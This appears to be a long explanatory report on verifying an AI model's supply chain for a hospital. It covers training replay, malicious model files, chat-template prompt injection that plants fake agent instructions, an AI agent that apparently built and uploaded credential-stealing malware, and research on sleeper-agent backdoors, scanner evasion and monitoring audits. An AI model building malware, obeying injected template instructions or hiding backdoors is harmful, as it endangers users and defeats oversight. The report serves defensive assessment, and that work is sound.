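Replaying the run also takes a lot of computing time. Most steps took about 28 seconds on the 48 GPUs, so one GPU of the same type would need about 22 minutes per step and more than three and a half years for the entire run. Donaghy and colleagues want volunteers to divide the steps among themselves. Until the volunteers have replayed every step, a backdoor could have been introduced in one that nobody has checked.

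The team claims that a single final hash "definitively proves" that the model was trained as declared, but the hash can't prove this until others have replayed the steps that lead to it. The volunteers must also use Gensyn's proprietary library for the calculations. If that library had a hidden flaw, every volunteer would reproduce it, just as Thompson's rebuilders would reproduce the login backdoor.

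Rhyner and colleagues found a faster way to make the order of addition irrelevant. Numbers with only 4 bits have so few digits that a GPU can usually add their products without rounding, so any order gives the same sum. Their software checks that no rounding occurs and uses a slower, exact method where the check fails or rarely succeeds. Over 200 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model had exactly the same weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips. For models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each step took between 11.8% and 60.5% longer at the larger input sizes tested. A full training run is far longer than 200 steps, but many developers could probably accept a slowdown in this range.

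### Auditing a fine-tuning run

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, designed an audit for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model, which is close to the hospital's situation. It works as follows:

1. The company records a hash of the training state after every step and saves the full state at intervals.
2. When training ends, it seals these records so that it can't change them without detection.
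3. Only then does the auditor draw the steps to check.
4. For each one, the auditor loads the last saved state before it, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results.

Xia and colleagues exactly repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so the saved states take up little space.

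The auditor can also concentrate on steps where the company's records show unusual jumps. In two tests with altered learning rates, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with purely random selection. When the company had skipped some updates instead, the records rarely looked unusual, and this strategy took 38% longer. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps they had altered. A real auditor wouldn't know this and might run too few checks.

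The hospital's vendor trained for only 29 minutes on eight GPUs, so an outside firm could repeat the whole run using about four GPU-hours. This would avoid the uncertainty of sampling. The firm would need the same type of machine, the saved container and all the inputs. The vendor would have to plan for this before training, because the original run must be deterministic. The firm would also need the clinics' permission to use patients' reports, which may take longer to arrange than the training.

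Repeating the training run wouldn't expose wrong labels that were in the dataset from the start. Xia and colleagues say their audit can't detect this kind of poisoning.

### Proving the training without showing it

A developer that won't show anyone its data or weights could, in principle, supply a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that lets others check the result of a calculation without seeing its private inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the data and weights without revealing them, and then proves that training on that data produced those weights.

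Most of these proofs take seconds or less to check, but producing them is very slow, because the developer has to express every operation in the training run as equations. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several earlier systems, including Kaizen, ZKAudit and one by Garg and colleagues. *zkDL* (2023) reports a much faster proof for a simple network.

| System | What it trained | Time to produce the proof |
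|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | A simple statistical model with 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, after about an hour for the commitment |
| zkDL, 2023 | A network with 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step |
| ZKAudit, 2024 | An image classifier with 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds per step |
| Kaizen, 2024 | An image classifier with 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |

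The times give an idea of the scale but aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things about different networks. If the vendor trained on 64 reports at a time, its three passes through 30,000 reports would take about 1,400 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take two weeks, even for a model almost 800 times smaller than the vendor's. Such a proof is infeasible for a base model that trains for tens of thousands of steps. Newer systems such as VeriLoRA prove LoRA fine-tuning of language models, but Xia and colleagues note that generating the proof adds overhead there too.

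Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove how well the finished model scores on test texts instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates add up the times of separate operations on artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer.

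zkLLMPoT could be useful for closed models, because an auditor could confirm a score without seeing the weights, and the developer couldn't substitute a better model for the test. Although the name refers to a "proof of training", the proof doesn't establish which data or code produced the model.

### Which steps an assessor can repeat today

| Step | Who can repeat it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
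| Converting released weights into llama.cpp's format | Anyone with the weights and the same version of the converter | An ordinary computer |
| Quantizing with llama.cpp | Anyone who also has the calibration file, the list of exceptions and the build settings | An ordinary computer |
| A short fine-tuning run | A firm with the data, the base model and the same type of machine | About as much computing as the original run, which must have been deterministic |
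| Training Open-1B | Volunteers, one step at a time | About 22 minutes per step on a data-center GPU, or years for the whole run |
| Training most other base models | In practice, only the developer, and only if it planned for this | Up to the full cost of the original training |

For the conversion step, Liu and Tsai tried only one model, and it matched exactly.

The hospital should ask for the quantization check first. It takes little compute, and a match would show that the delivered weights came from the fine-tuned weights named in the vendor's training record. Repeating the fine-tuning run makes sense for a major release, if the clinics agree. For the base model, the hospital will have to rely on the laboratory's signed records, or on hardware attestation if the laboratory used it.

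For a closed model, only an auditor given access by the provider could repeat any of these steps, probably on the provider's own machines. The hospital would then be trusting the auditor's report that the hashes matched.

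## What can inspecting the model file reveal?

The hospital can't repeat the training of its base model, and it may see only part of the vendor's records. But it can search the delivered bundle, which is on its own server. It can look for malicious code, meaning ordinary instructions packed in with the model, and for malicious behavior that the weights have learned, such as labeling every report on one brand of implant as routine. Searching for code resembles a virus scan and works fairly well on known tricks. Learned behavior is much harder to find, so a clean result is weaker evidence that none is there.

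### Files that run code when they open

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and one kind of instruction calls a Python function. Legitimate models use this for harmless functions, such as one that turns a block of bytes into a table of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that connects to their own server, and the computer will call it while loading the model. Cesarano and Monperrus mention that in February 2024 researchers found roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face containing code of this kind.

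The safetensors format removes the danger by leaving out instructions. A safetensors file has a header with the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers. But Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Most of these models need the PyTorch library, which since version 2.6 has accepted only data and a short list of approved functions by default. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but a flaw let some malicious files run code anyway.

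A safe weight format doesn't protect users from code elsewhere in the model bundle. Some models have an architecture that the standard loading library doesn't support, so their developers supply Python files that define it, and the settings file points the loader to them. In Hugging Face's `transformers` library, users must set `trust_remote_code=True` to load these files, which allows the developers' code to run on their machine.

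| Part of a bundle | What it can do | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Call Python functions while loading | Which functions it calls, or whether the producer offers safetensors |
| Safetensors weights | Nothing while loading | Little, since the loader rejects a file with unexplained bytes |
| GGUF file | Nothing while loading, but it can carry extra bytes and a template | Whether the header accounts for every byte, and what the template adds |
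| Python files | Anything the user's account may do | The code, by reading it |
| Separate template | Add text to every prompt | The text, by reading it |

### How well code scanners work

A pickle scanner lists the functions that a file would call, without calling them, and compares them with a list of either dangerous or approved functions. Scanners that look for dangerous functions miss any that their developers didn't think of, while those that allow only approved functions also flag harmless models that do something unusual. Other tools compare files with known malware, or load the model on an isolated machine and watch for suspicious activity such as a network connection.

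PickleBall reads the source code of a machine-learning library, identifies which functions that library's models need, and allows only those. In the researchers' tests, it stopped every malicious model but also refused to load about a fifth of the harmless ones. The existing scanners they tested missed some models already known to be malicious.

Scanners do worse against someone who has studied them. For *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), Liu, Meng and colleagues examined five machine-learning frameworks and found 22 ways they can end up loading a pickle. Existing scanners missed 19 of them. The team also collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and 89% got past the best scanner. These rates describe a capable attacker who tests files against the scanner first. A scanner will catch a larger share of careless uploads.

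A scanner's flag doesn't prove that a model file is an attack. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If a scanner flags the vendor's file, the assessor should ask which function caused the alert and what the model uses it for.

Attackers have also used broken or unusual files to evade scanners. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models packaged so that the hub's scanner couldn't read them properly. The scanner reported a file error but no dangerous functions. The malicious instructions would still have run because they came before the damaged part of the file. The models apparently stayed online for more than eight months. An assessor should therefore treat "could not scan" as a failed check.

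In March 2026, a repository labelled as a Qwen2 language model contained a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file and no real weights. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an individual report, reports 108 downloads in three days, during which Hugging Face's scanners either found no issue or hadn't finished. The file size would have been enough to show that the model was fake, because even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

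### The November 2026 scan

The largest published search for tampered models covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The title overstates the harm, since Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and nobody knows how many people ran the malware.

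The account Mir2k published two of the models. Each model file had a Windows program attached after the last table of weights, in a part that software for running GGUF models never reads. This malware could steal passwords and control the computer remotely, but it couldn't start by itself. The attacker therefore altered the file's chat template, which is a small program, to add an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied that command into Windows would unpack and start the malware.

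The attacker uploaded the models with clean templates on November 22 and 24, then changed the templates on November 26, the day of the scan. A check two days earlier would have found nothing wrong with the templates, though it could have found the extra bytes.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and had no hidden program. When the user's message contained a common phrase, their template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This attack works only if the agent has permission to run commands. It would fail on the hospital's model, which only sorts reports, but a similar template could insert an instruction to mark certain reports as routine.

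ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) adds that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert. A pickle scanner looks for function calls, and a GGUF file has none. Checking templates for suspicious words can also miss an attack. The security company JFrog recommends looking for terms such as `subprocess` and `eval`, which appear when a template tries to escape from the program that runs it. Düzgün's templates only added text to the conversation, as every template does, so a person or a tool has to judge what the text means.

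According to Düzgün, Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* showed in July 2025 that a template can carry hidden instructions. Fogel and colleagues measured the attack on 18 models in 2026. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker who combined such a template with a program hidden in the same file.

According to ThreatRoundup, the scan parsed 572,184 templates without running them. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310. The scan looked for tampering in templates and extra bytes, so it couldn't find a backdoor in the weights. It also left out private repositories, other hubs and anything Hugging Face had already taken down. The five malicious models found among 3.27 million repositories are therefore a minimum.

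At this scale, a tool that wrongly flagged one template in a thousand would have produced about 570 false alarms alongside the five real cases, and someone would have had to read them all. That work is manageable because templates are short. The extra bytes are even easier to check, since there is no legitimate reason for a GGUF file to contain a Windows program.

### Malware built by an AI agent

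Two days before the scan, JFrog found a campaign that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes the findings. The first model was disguised as a version of Llama 3.2, and its settings file pointed the loader to malicious Python files. The code collected passwords and keys from the machine that loaded it and sent them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. It first ran on the agent's machine, 14 seconds after the upload, which is how JFrog learned about the agent.

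Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A scanner that examines only weight files has nothing to examine in such a repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. The scan on November 26 wouldn't have counted these repositories because they were already offline.

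The agent doesn't seem to have invented a new technique. But an agent that can write, upload and test a malicious model within hours can easily try many variations, and scanners will have to keep up with them. The hospital can avoid this attack by refusing any bundle that needs its own Python files, or by having someone read those files first.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Because testers are unlikely to hit on a backdoor's trigger by chance, detectors look for side effects of the backdoor instead.

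Some detection methods examine the model's weights. A researcher can train hundreds of small models, plant backdoors in half of them, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weights. The classifier works best on models similar to those it learned from, so applying this method to large language models would mean training hundreds of them, which is too expensive.

Other detectors examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), by researchers at Anthropic, tested this on models that the company had deliberately backdoored. The researchers built a detector from the difference between the model's activations when it answered yes and no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the detector gave the one with the trigger a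 higher suspicion score more than 99% of the time. It can flag a trigger when one appears in a prompt, but it doesn't find the trigger in advance. The researchers warned that a backdoor planted for an experiment may be easier to detect than one that arose in another way.

A third approach searches through the model's outputs. Trigger inversion tries many phrases to find one that changes the model's answers to many unrelated prompts. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the malicious answer instead. If an attacker trained a model to give one fixed answer, the first word or two of that answer may be enough to make the model complete the rest. *BAIT* therefore tries possible first words and looks for an answer that the model completes with unusually high probability. In Shen and colleagues' tests on 153 language models, it outperformed five earlier methods.

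### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that needs no information about the trigger or the malicious behavior. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. Backdoored models tend to have memorized their poisoned examples, so some of the output repeats parts of them.
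2. It collects phrases that keep coming up in this output.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and measures the model's response. A real trigger tends to make the answers much more predictable. The model also processes the trigger's words largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It ranks the phrases and reports those that behave like triggers.

The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) in models trained to produce one fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and it works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. It did less well on models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies.

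As a rough estimate, suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind tested, and that the scanner finds 88% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. A clean result would then lower the chance that the hospital's model has such a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000, and an alarm would raise it to about 1 in 60. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and the investigation is fairly simple because the scanner reports the suspected trigger.

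The backdoor in the hospital example would be difficult for this scanner to detect, because "routine" is already the most common answer and a trigger that produces it doesn't stand out. A targeted test would probably work better. The hospital could take 200 urgent reports, insert the name of each implant brand in turn, and see whether the model's answer changes. With 50 brands, that means 10,000 short requests. This test would find the backdoor only if the hospital guessed the right kind of trigger.

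### Contests with planted backdoors

Contests give a more independent measure of detectors, because the organizers plant the backdoors and keep the answers secret. In the *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023*, organizers told contestants which harmful outputs they had planted in language models and asked for the triggers. The best entries recovered about 16% of them, no better than a simple baseline that guessed sentences similar to the known examples. But contestants found many other phrases that produced the harmful outputs, so finding a phrase that works doesn't show that anybody planted it. The final report of TrojAI, a research program on backdoors funded by the US intelligence agencies, describes similar "natural" triggers in clean models.

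Contestants did better in a 2024 contest described in *Competition Report: Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs*. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) had given each of five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 a different secret phrase that made it answer harmful requests. The best teams found phrases that worked almost as well as the planted ones by comparing the copies and concentrating on words whose internal representations differed most between them. An assessor rarely has five related models with different secret phrases, but may be able to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model.

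What an assessor finds also depends on their access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal, which isn't quite a backdoor, and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only send requests to the model and had neither the weights nor the training data. Customers of closed models usually have the same limited access.

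### The undetectability theorem

If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no detector will find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their setting, a customer pays a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The model does well on the customer's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer.

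"Undetectable" here means that no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than random guessing would. The paper proves this for two kinds of customer.

Some customers can only send inputs and read the answers. The company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor from them in any classifier. The backdoored model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer if it is. To find such an input, a customer would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Someone who could examine the network might still notice the part that checks signatures.

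The other kind of customer has the whole model and the training data. For this customer, the proof covers one simple type of model, which uses random Fourier features. An honest company draws many random lists of numbers, *w*, and uses each to compute one feature of the input *x*, cos(2π(*w·x* + *b*)), where *b* is a random shift. It then trains only the last step, which combines the features into an answer.

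A dishonest company picks a secret pattern *s* and draws each *w* so that *w·s* is very close to a half, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −0.5. Adding *s* to the input then moves every cosine by half a turn:

```
cos(2π(w·(x + s) + b))  ≈  cos(2π(w·x + b) + π)  =  −cos(2π(w·x + b))
```

Every feature changes sign, so the final answer flips. The company cheated only when it drew the random numbers, and did not tamper with the data or the training procedure.

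The customer could expose the company by noticing that the lists aren't quite random. The theorem assumes that no efficient program can do this without knowing *s*. Cryptographers call this problem continuous learning with errors, and they have good reason to think it is hard. An efficient solution would let quantum computers efficiently solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which nobody currently knows how to do.

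### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. An attacker who slips a few hundred poisoned documents into a dataset isn't using the theorem's construction, and the resulting backdoor may leave traces. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests because the models had memorized their poisoned examples.

The proof for customers with full access also doesn't cover large language models, which learn nearly all their weights instead of keeping random ones. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the result to much more general networks, including language models. Their method relies on obfuscation, which means scrambling a program cryptographically so that nobody can work out how it operates. No known obfuscation method is fast enough for a real model. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer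 Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that even someone with the weights can't trigger without the key. An assessor might still see that the model contains something odd.

The result for customers who can only send requests is more worrying in practice because it applies to any classifier. A hospital that uses a closed model over the internet can't rule out a backdoor, however many test requests it sends.

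The theorem also shows where other evidence would help. The random-features version of the backdoor requires the company to choose the random numbers. If the customer supplied them and the company proved that it had used them in training, the company couldn't plant this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest such a procedure, but it wouldn't help if the data was already poisoned.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

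A customer could try to remove a possible backdoor by training the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can build one that survives this. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's researchers trained language models to misbehave in response to a trigger, and the behavior persisted through ordinary safety training.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes a different approach, which leaves the model unchanged but never sends it the customer's actual input. Suppose a model should triple any number it receives, but a backdoor makes it answer 99 for 4. To get the answer for 4, the customer picks a random number, say 7, and asks the model about 11 (4 + 7) and 7. The model answers 33 and 21, and the difference is 12, the correct answer for 4. The customer never sent the number that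 triggers the backdoor. Repeating this with other random numbers protects against an occasional wrong answer.

This method works without access to the weights, and even if the backdoor is undetectable. But the customer has to know that the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Radiology reports don't, so the hospital can't use this method.

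The hospital could apply the general idea by having another program rewrite each report in a standard form before the model reads it. That might remove a trigger that depends on odd wording or punctuation. It wouldn't remove a trigger that is the name of an implant, because doctors need that name in the report. A bad rewrite could also introduce errors.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines a defender who only has to recognize a trigger when it arrives. It proves that this is feasible for models simple enough to learn efficiently from examples, if the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. For general programs, obfuscation can again defeat the defender.

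### Using inspection and provenance together

Checking for extra bytes would expose the program hidden in Mir2k's models even if the account had signed them. Provenance is more useful for the false labels in the hospital example, because a scan of the weights may find nothing, but the assessor can follow the training record to the dataset and the labeler.

Provenance can also make inspection easier. If the vendor names its base model and supplies the hash, the assessor can download that model and compare the two models' templates. There may be only three lines that differ, which the assessor can read in a minute. The assessor can also give both models the same reports and examine the cases where their answers differ, although fine-tuning will cause many harmless differences.

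Once someone has identified a malicious file, others can use its hash to recognise copies. Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories by November 29. Downloads had reached 2,807 before then, according to the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026). KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on November 29 on Ollama, another service for sharing models. The journalists could identify it without downloading or scanning it because its SHA-256 hash matched the one in Düzgün's report.

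For the same reason, the hospital should record the hash of every file it scans, along with the scanner's version and the date. Scanners improve, so an unchanged file that passed in October may fail in December. The hospital can check its stored hashes against each new list of malicious files in seconds, and it can rescan its models when the tools improve.

Some malicious models will pass every available check. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what a model's software can do while running. The hospital's server needs to read reports and write a flag next to each one. If the hospital blocks the server's internet access and keeps other patient records off it, hidden code could do much less damage. These limits wouldn't stop a backdoor that marks an urgent report as routine, because the model's job is to write those flags.

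## How are the findings combined into a verdict?

The hospital's assessor now has signatures, training records, review logs, a recomputed quantization and some scan results. These support different claims about the model, and some claims have no evidence. Before the hospital decides whether to use the model, the assessor has to set out which claims matter and how strong the evidence is for each.

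### An assessment in seven steps

1. Fix the artifact by listing every file in the bundle with its hash.
2. State the claims to check and the attackers to consider.
3. Before seeing any evidence, write down the expected values and the results that would make a claim fail.
4. Collect the evidence, where possible from whoever created it instead of through the vendor.
5. Test it by verifying signatures, recalculating hashes and repeating production steps.
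6. Record the gaps, including any request that the vendor refused.
7. State a conclusion for each claim, with its scope and an expiry date.

For step 2, the assessor can use CoSAI's three kinds of claim. An integrity claim identifies the exact file, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim covers other facts, such as a test score. A supply chain assessment deals mainly with integrity and provenance.

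Which evidence counts depends on which attackers the assessment covers. The hospital might consider an intruder on the download server, a dishonest engineer at the vendor and a dishonest vendor, but leave out a government that can subvert a chip manufacturer. The vendor's signature is good evidence that the intruder didn't tamper with the model, but it doesn't show that the vendor is honest.

Step 3 helps the assessor resist plausible excuses. A vendor may offer a reasonable-sounding explanation, such as that an engineer skipped review only once, for an urgent fix. The hospital can more easily call this a failure if it has already written that any unapproved change in the training code counts as one. Teams that use an automated attestation gate have to write their criteria in advance anyway, because the gate's rules must be set before a model arrives.

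In step 6, it matters whether a gap exists because the vendor never kept a record or because it refuses to show one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. A vendor has a good reason to withhold patients' reports, especially if it offers to let an outside firm check them, but it probably has no good reason to withhold the approval records for its training script.

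### The verdict on the hospital's model

Suppose the assessor has checked six claims about version 2.1 of the radiology model.

| Claim | Evidence received | Strength | Gap | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital has the files that the vendor released | A valid signature on the whole bundle, from the signer named in the contract | Strong against outsiders | A thief with the vendor's account could also sign | Pass |
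| The 4-bit weights are a faithful conversion | An outside firm repeated the quantization and got identical weights | Outsider's recomputation | The match doesn't cover earlier steps | Pass |
| The vendor fine-tuned the model from the stated code, base model and reports | A training record signed by the cloud provider, with every expected hash | Platform's signed statement | The provider's administrators could forge it | Pass |
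| The base model is the laboratory's release | The hash in the training record matches the laboratory's signed file | Platform's statement and the assessor's own check | The signature doesn't show how the laboratory made it | Pass |
| Two engineers approved every change to the training code since February 1 | The hosting platform's log of all changes | Platform's record | The log doesn't show how carefully they read | Fail |
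| The laboratory trained the base model only on the sources it names | A model card | Declaration | No training records | Unknown |

The fifth claim fails because the vendor trained the model with a script that included the unreviewed fix of March 3. The training record is still accurate, since it identifies the script by its hash, but the script contains lines that only one person has read.

The hospital may not have to reject the model. It can ask the vendor to have two engineers who didn't write the fix read it now, which may take ten minutes. If they find nothing wrong, the hospital may reasonably go ahead. But the finding should stay in the report, because one engineer was able to switch off a control the vendor said it had.

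An average would hide which claim failed. If a pass counts as 1, an unknown as a half and a failure as 0, the vendor scores 4.5 out of 6, or 75%. It would score the same if the review claim had passed and the signature check had failed, but then the hospital might have an attacker's file on its server and shouldn't run it at all. The vendor could also raise its score to 85% without fixing anything if the assessment included four more claims that are easy to meet, such as having a written security policy.

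The assessor should therefore report each finding separately and state a conclusion in words, such as this one:

> On June 1, 2026, we examined the four files of radiology-triage-2.1 listed below by hash. They are the files the vendor released, and their weights come from the fine-tuning run of March 10. One change to the training code had no second approval. We have no evidence of how the laboratory trained the base model. We assumed that the cloud provider's administrators were honest. This conclusion expires on December 1, or earlier if the vendor reports a stolen signing key or someone finds a fault in the base model or the reports.

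Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. They warn that a conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and settings. Findings about a fixed file last longer, because nothing the vendor does in July can change how it trained the model in March, although new evidence may show that the assessor was wrong. The finding about code review applies only to this version, so the May code needs another check before the hospital accepts a model trained on it.

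### What a weak input does to the conclusion

The hospital wants to conclude that nobody planted anything in the model. That is true only if no step was tampered with, including the laboratory's training of the base model, so strong evidence about the later steps can't make up for the missing evidence about the laboratory.

Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that nobody tampered with the model during each of four later steps (fine-tuning, quantization, signing and delivery), but only 70% confident about the base model. If these judgments are independent, the assessor can be about 67% confident in the whole chain. Perfect evidence for the four later steps would raise this to just 70%, while enough evidence to be 90% confident about the base model would raise it to 86%. Nobody can measure confidence this precisely, but the calculation shows that the hospital should next seek better evidence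 about the base model.

An SLSA level doesn't cover an artifact's dependencies, so an assessor has to rate each dependency separately and should report the weakest result next to the strongest.

Weak evidence limits only the claims that depend on it. The hospital still knows that it has the vendor's file, whatever the laboratory did. It can also limit the harm a hidden backdoor could do. If the model only changes the order of the doctors' worklist, and a doctor still reads every report the same day, a false "routine" label causes a delay of hours instead of a missed diagnosis.

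### Three positions from which to assess a model

An assessor may have only public files, a contract with the developer, or a desk inside the developer's office.

| Question | Downloader | Customer with contractual access | Auditor inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the released file? | Yes, if the developer signed it | Yes | Yes, if the auditor checks the copy that customers get |
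| Does the bundle contain known malicious code? | Yes, by scanning it | Yes | Yes |
| Was the quantization faithful? | Only if the original weights and settings are public | Yes, possibly through a firm that both sides trust | Yes |
| What went into training? | Only what the developer published | Signed records, if the contract names them | Records, code, data and system logs |
| Did two people approve the code? | Only if the repository is public | Approval records for the revision used | The records, and interviews with the reviewers |
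| Do staff follow the policies? | No | Rarely | Largely, in the areas examined |

The downloader has the least evidence, but anyone can repeat the downloader's checks. The downloader also has the most freedom to publish, because nobody can block an unfavorable result.

A customer's position depends on what the contract says. SLSA points out that closed software has no public source to compare with, so the customer has to judge how trustworthy the vendor's claims are. It suggests preferring vendors that back their claims with credible evidence, writing SLSA into the contract, or requiring certification by a trusted outside auditor. The hospital should ask for specific records before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. A small vendor may agree, but a large laboratory probably has little to lose by refusing one hospital.

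An auditor working inside the developer may learn from a colleague that an engineer trained the model on a personal machine over the weekend. A hospital using the model sees only the auditor's report, not this evidence. If the report doesn't identify the model by hash, the hospital can't be sure that the report applies to its own file. The auditor may also have examined only the best-run part of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" and note that developers keep many models, including internal versions and custom ones for particular customers.

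### Graded audits for closed frontier models

If the hospital used a closed frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), it couldn't complete step 1, because it would have no file to hash. It could record the provider's version name and send the same 200 test reports every week. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the provider had changed something, but wouldn't show what. For almost everything else, the hospital would depend on an auditor inside the developer.

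Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for such audits. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Evidence about the supply chain | What the audit can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The developer's statements about how it trained the model | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, parts of the training data, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
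| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and logs with cryptographic provenance | Compromised monitoring or hardware, and collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor relies largely on the developer's account of how it trained the model, so the audit adds little to a declaration for the purposes of a supply chain assessment. Level 2 is more useful to customers, partly because the auditor checks that the model it examines is the one the company has deployed. The proposal suggests doing this with statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's answers that help to identify it.

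Levels 3 and 4 need the tools for training records and protected hardware that researchers are still developing. The paper, published in January 2026, estimated that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if developers and funders invested heavily. Several of its contributors work for organizations that carry out such audits and would gain from more demand for them, so their case for more auditing deserves careful examination. However, the paper is unusually frank about what each level can miss.

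The proposal also explains that testing a closed model from outside isn't enough, because a company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems and stored weights exposed. An intruder who alters the weights there changes the model for every customer, and tests of logins and usage limits would not detect the change.

### What outsiders have checked so far

Outside reviewers have begun to work inside the largest developers, but mostly on other questions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on an earlier review, in which it had seen five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Public readers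 of a risk report may therefore have noticeably less evidence than its reviewers.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, came closer to a supply chain audit at OpenAI. From July 21 to August 11, each had a researcher examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. An assessor should record an unverified fix as a declaration until somebody tests it.

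In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these organizations may receive source code, checkpoints and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

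These projects don't aim to establish whether two people approved the training code, or whether the deployed weights are the ones that training produced. Apollo's work may provide some of this evidence. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that give Apollo access to records of interventions during training, which could reveal changes engineers made by hand.

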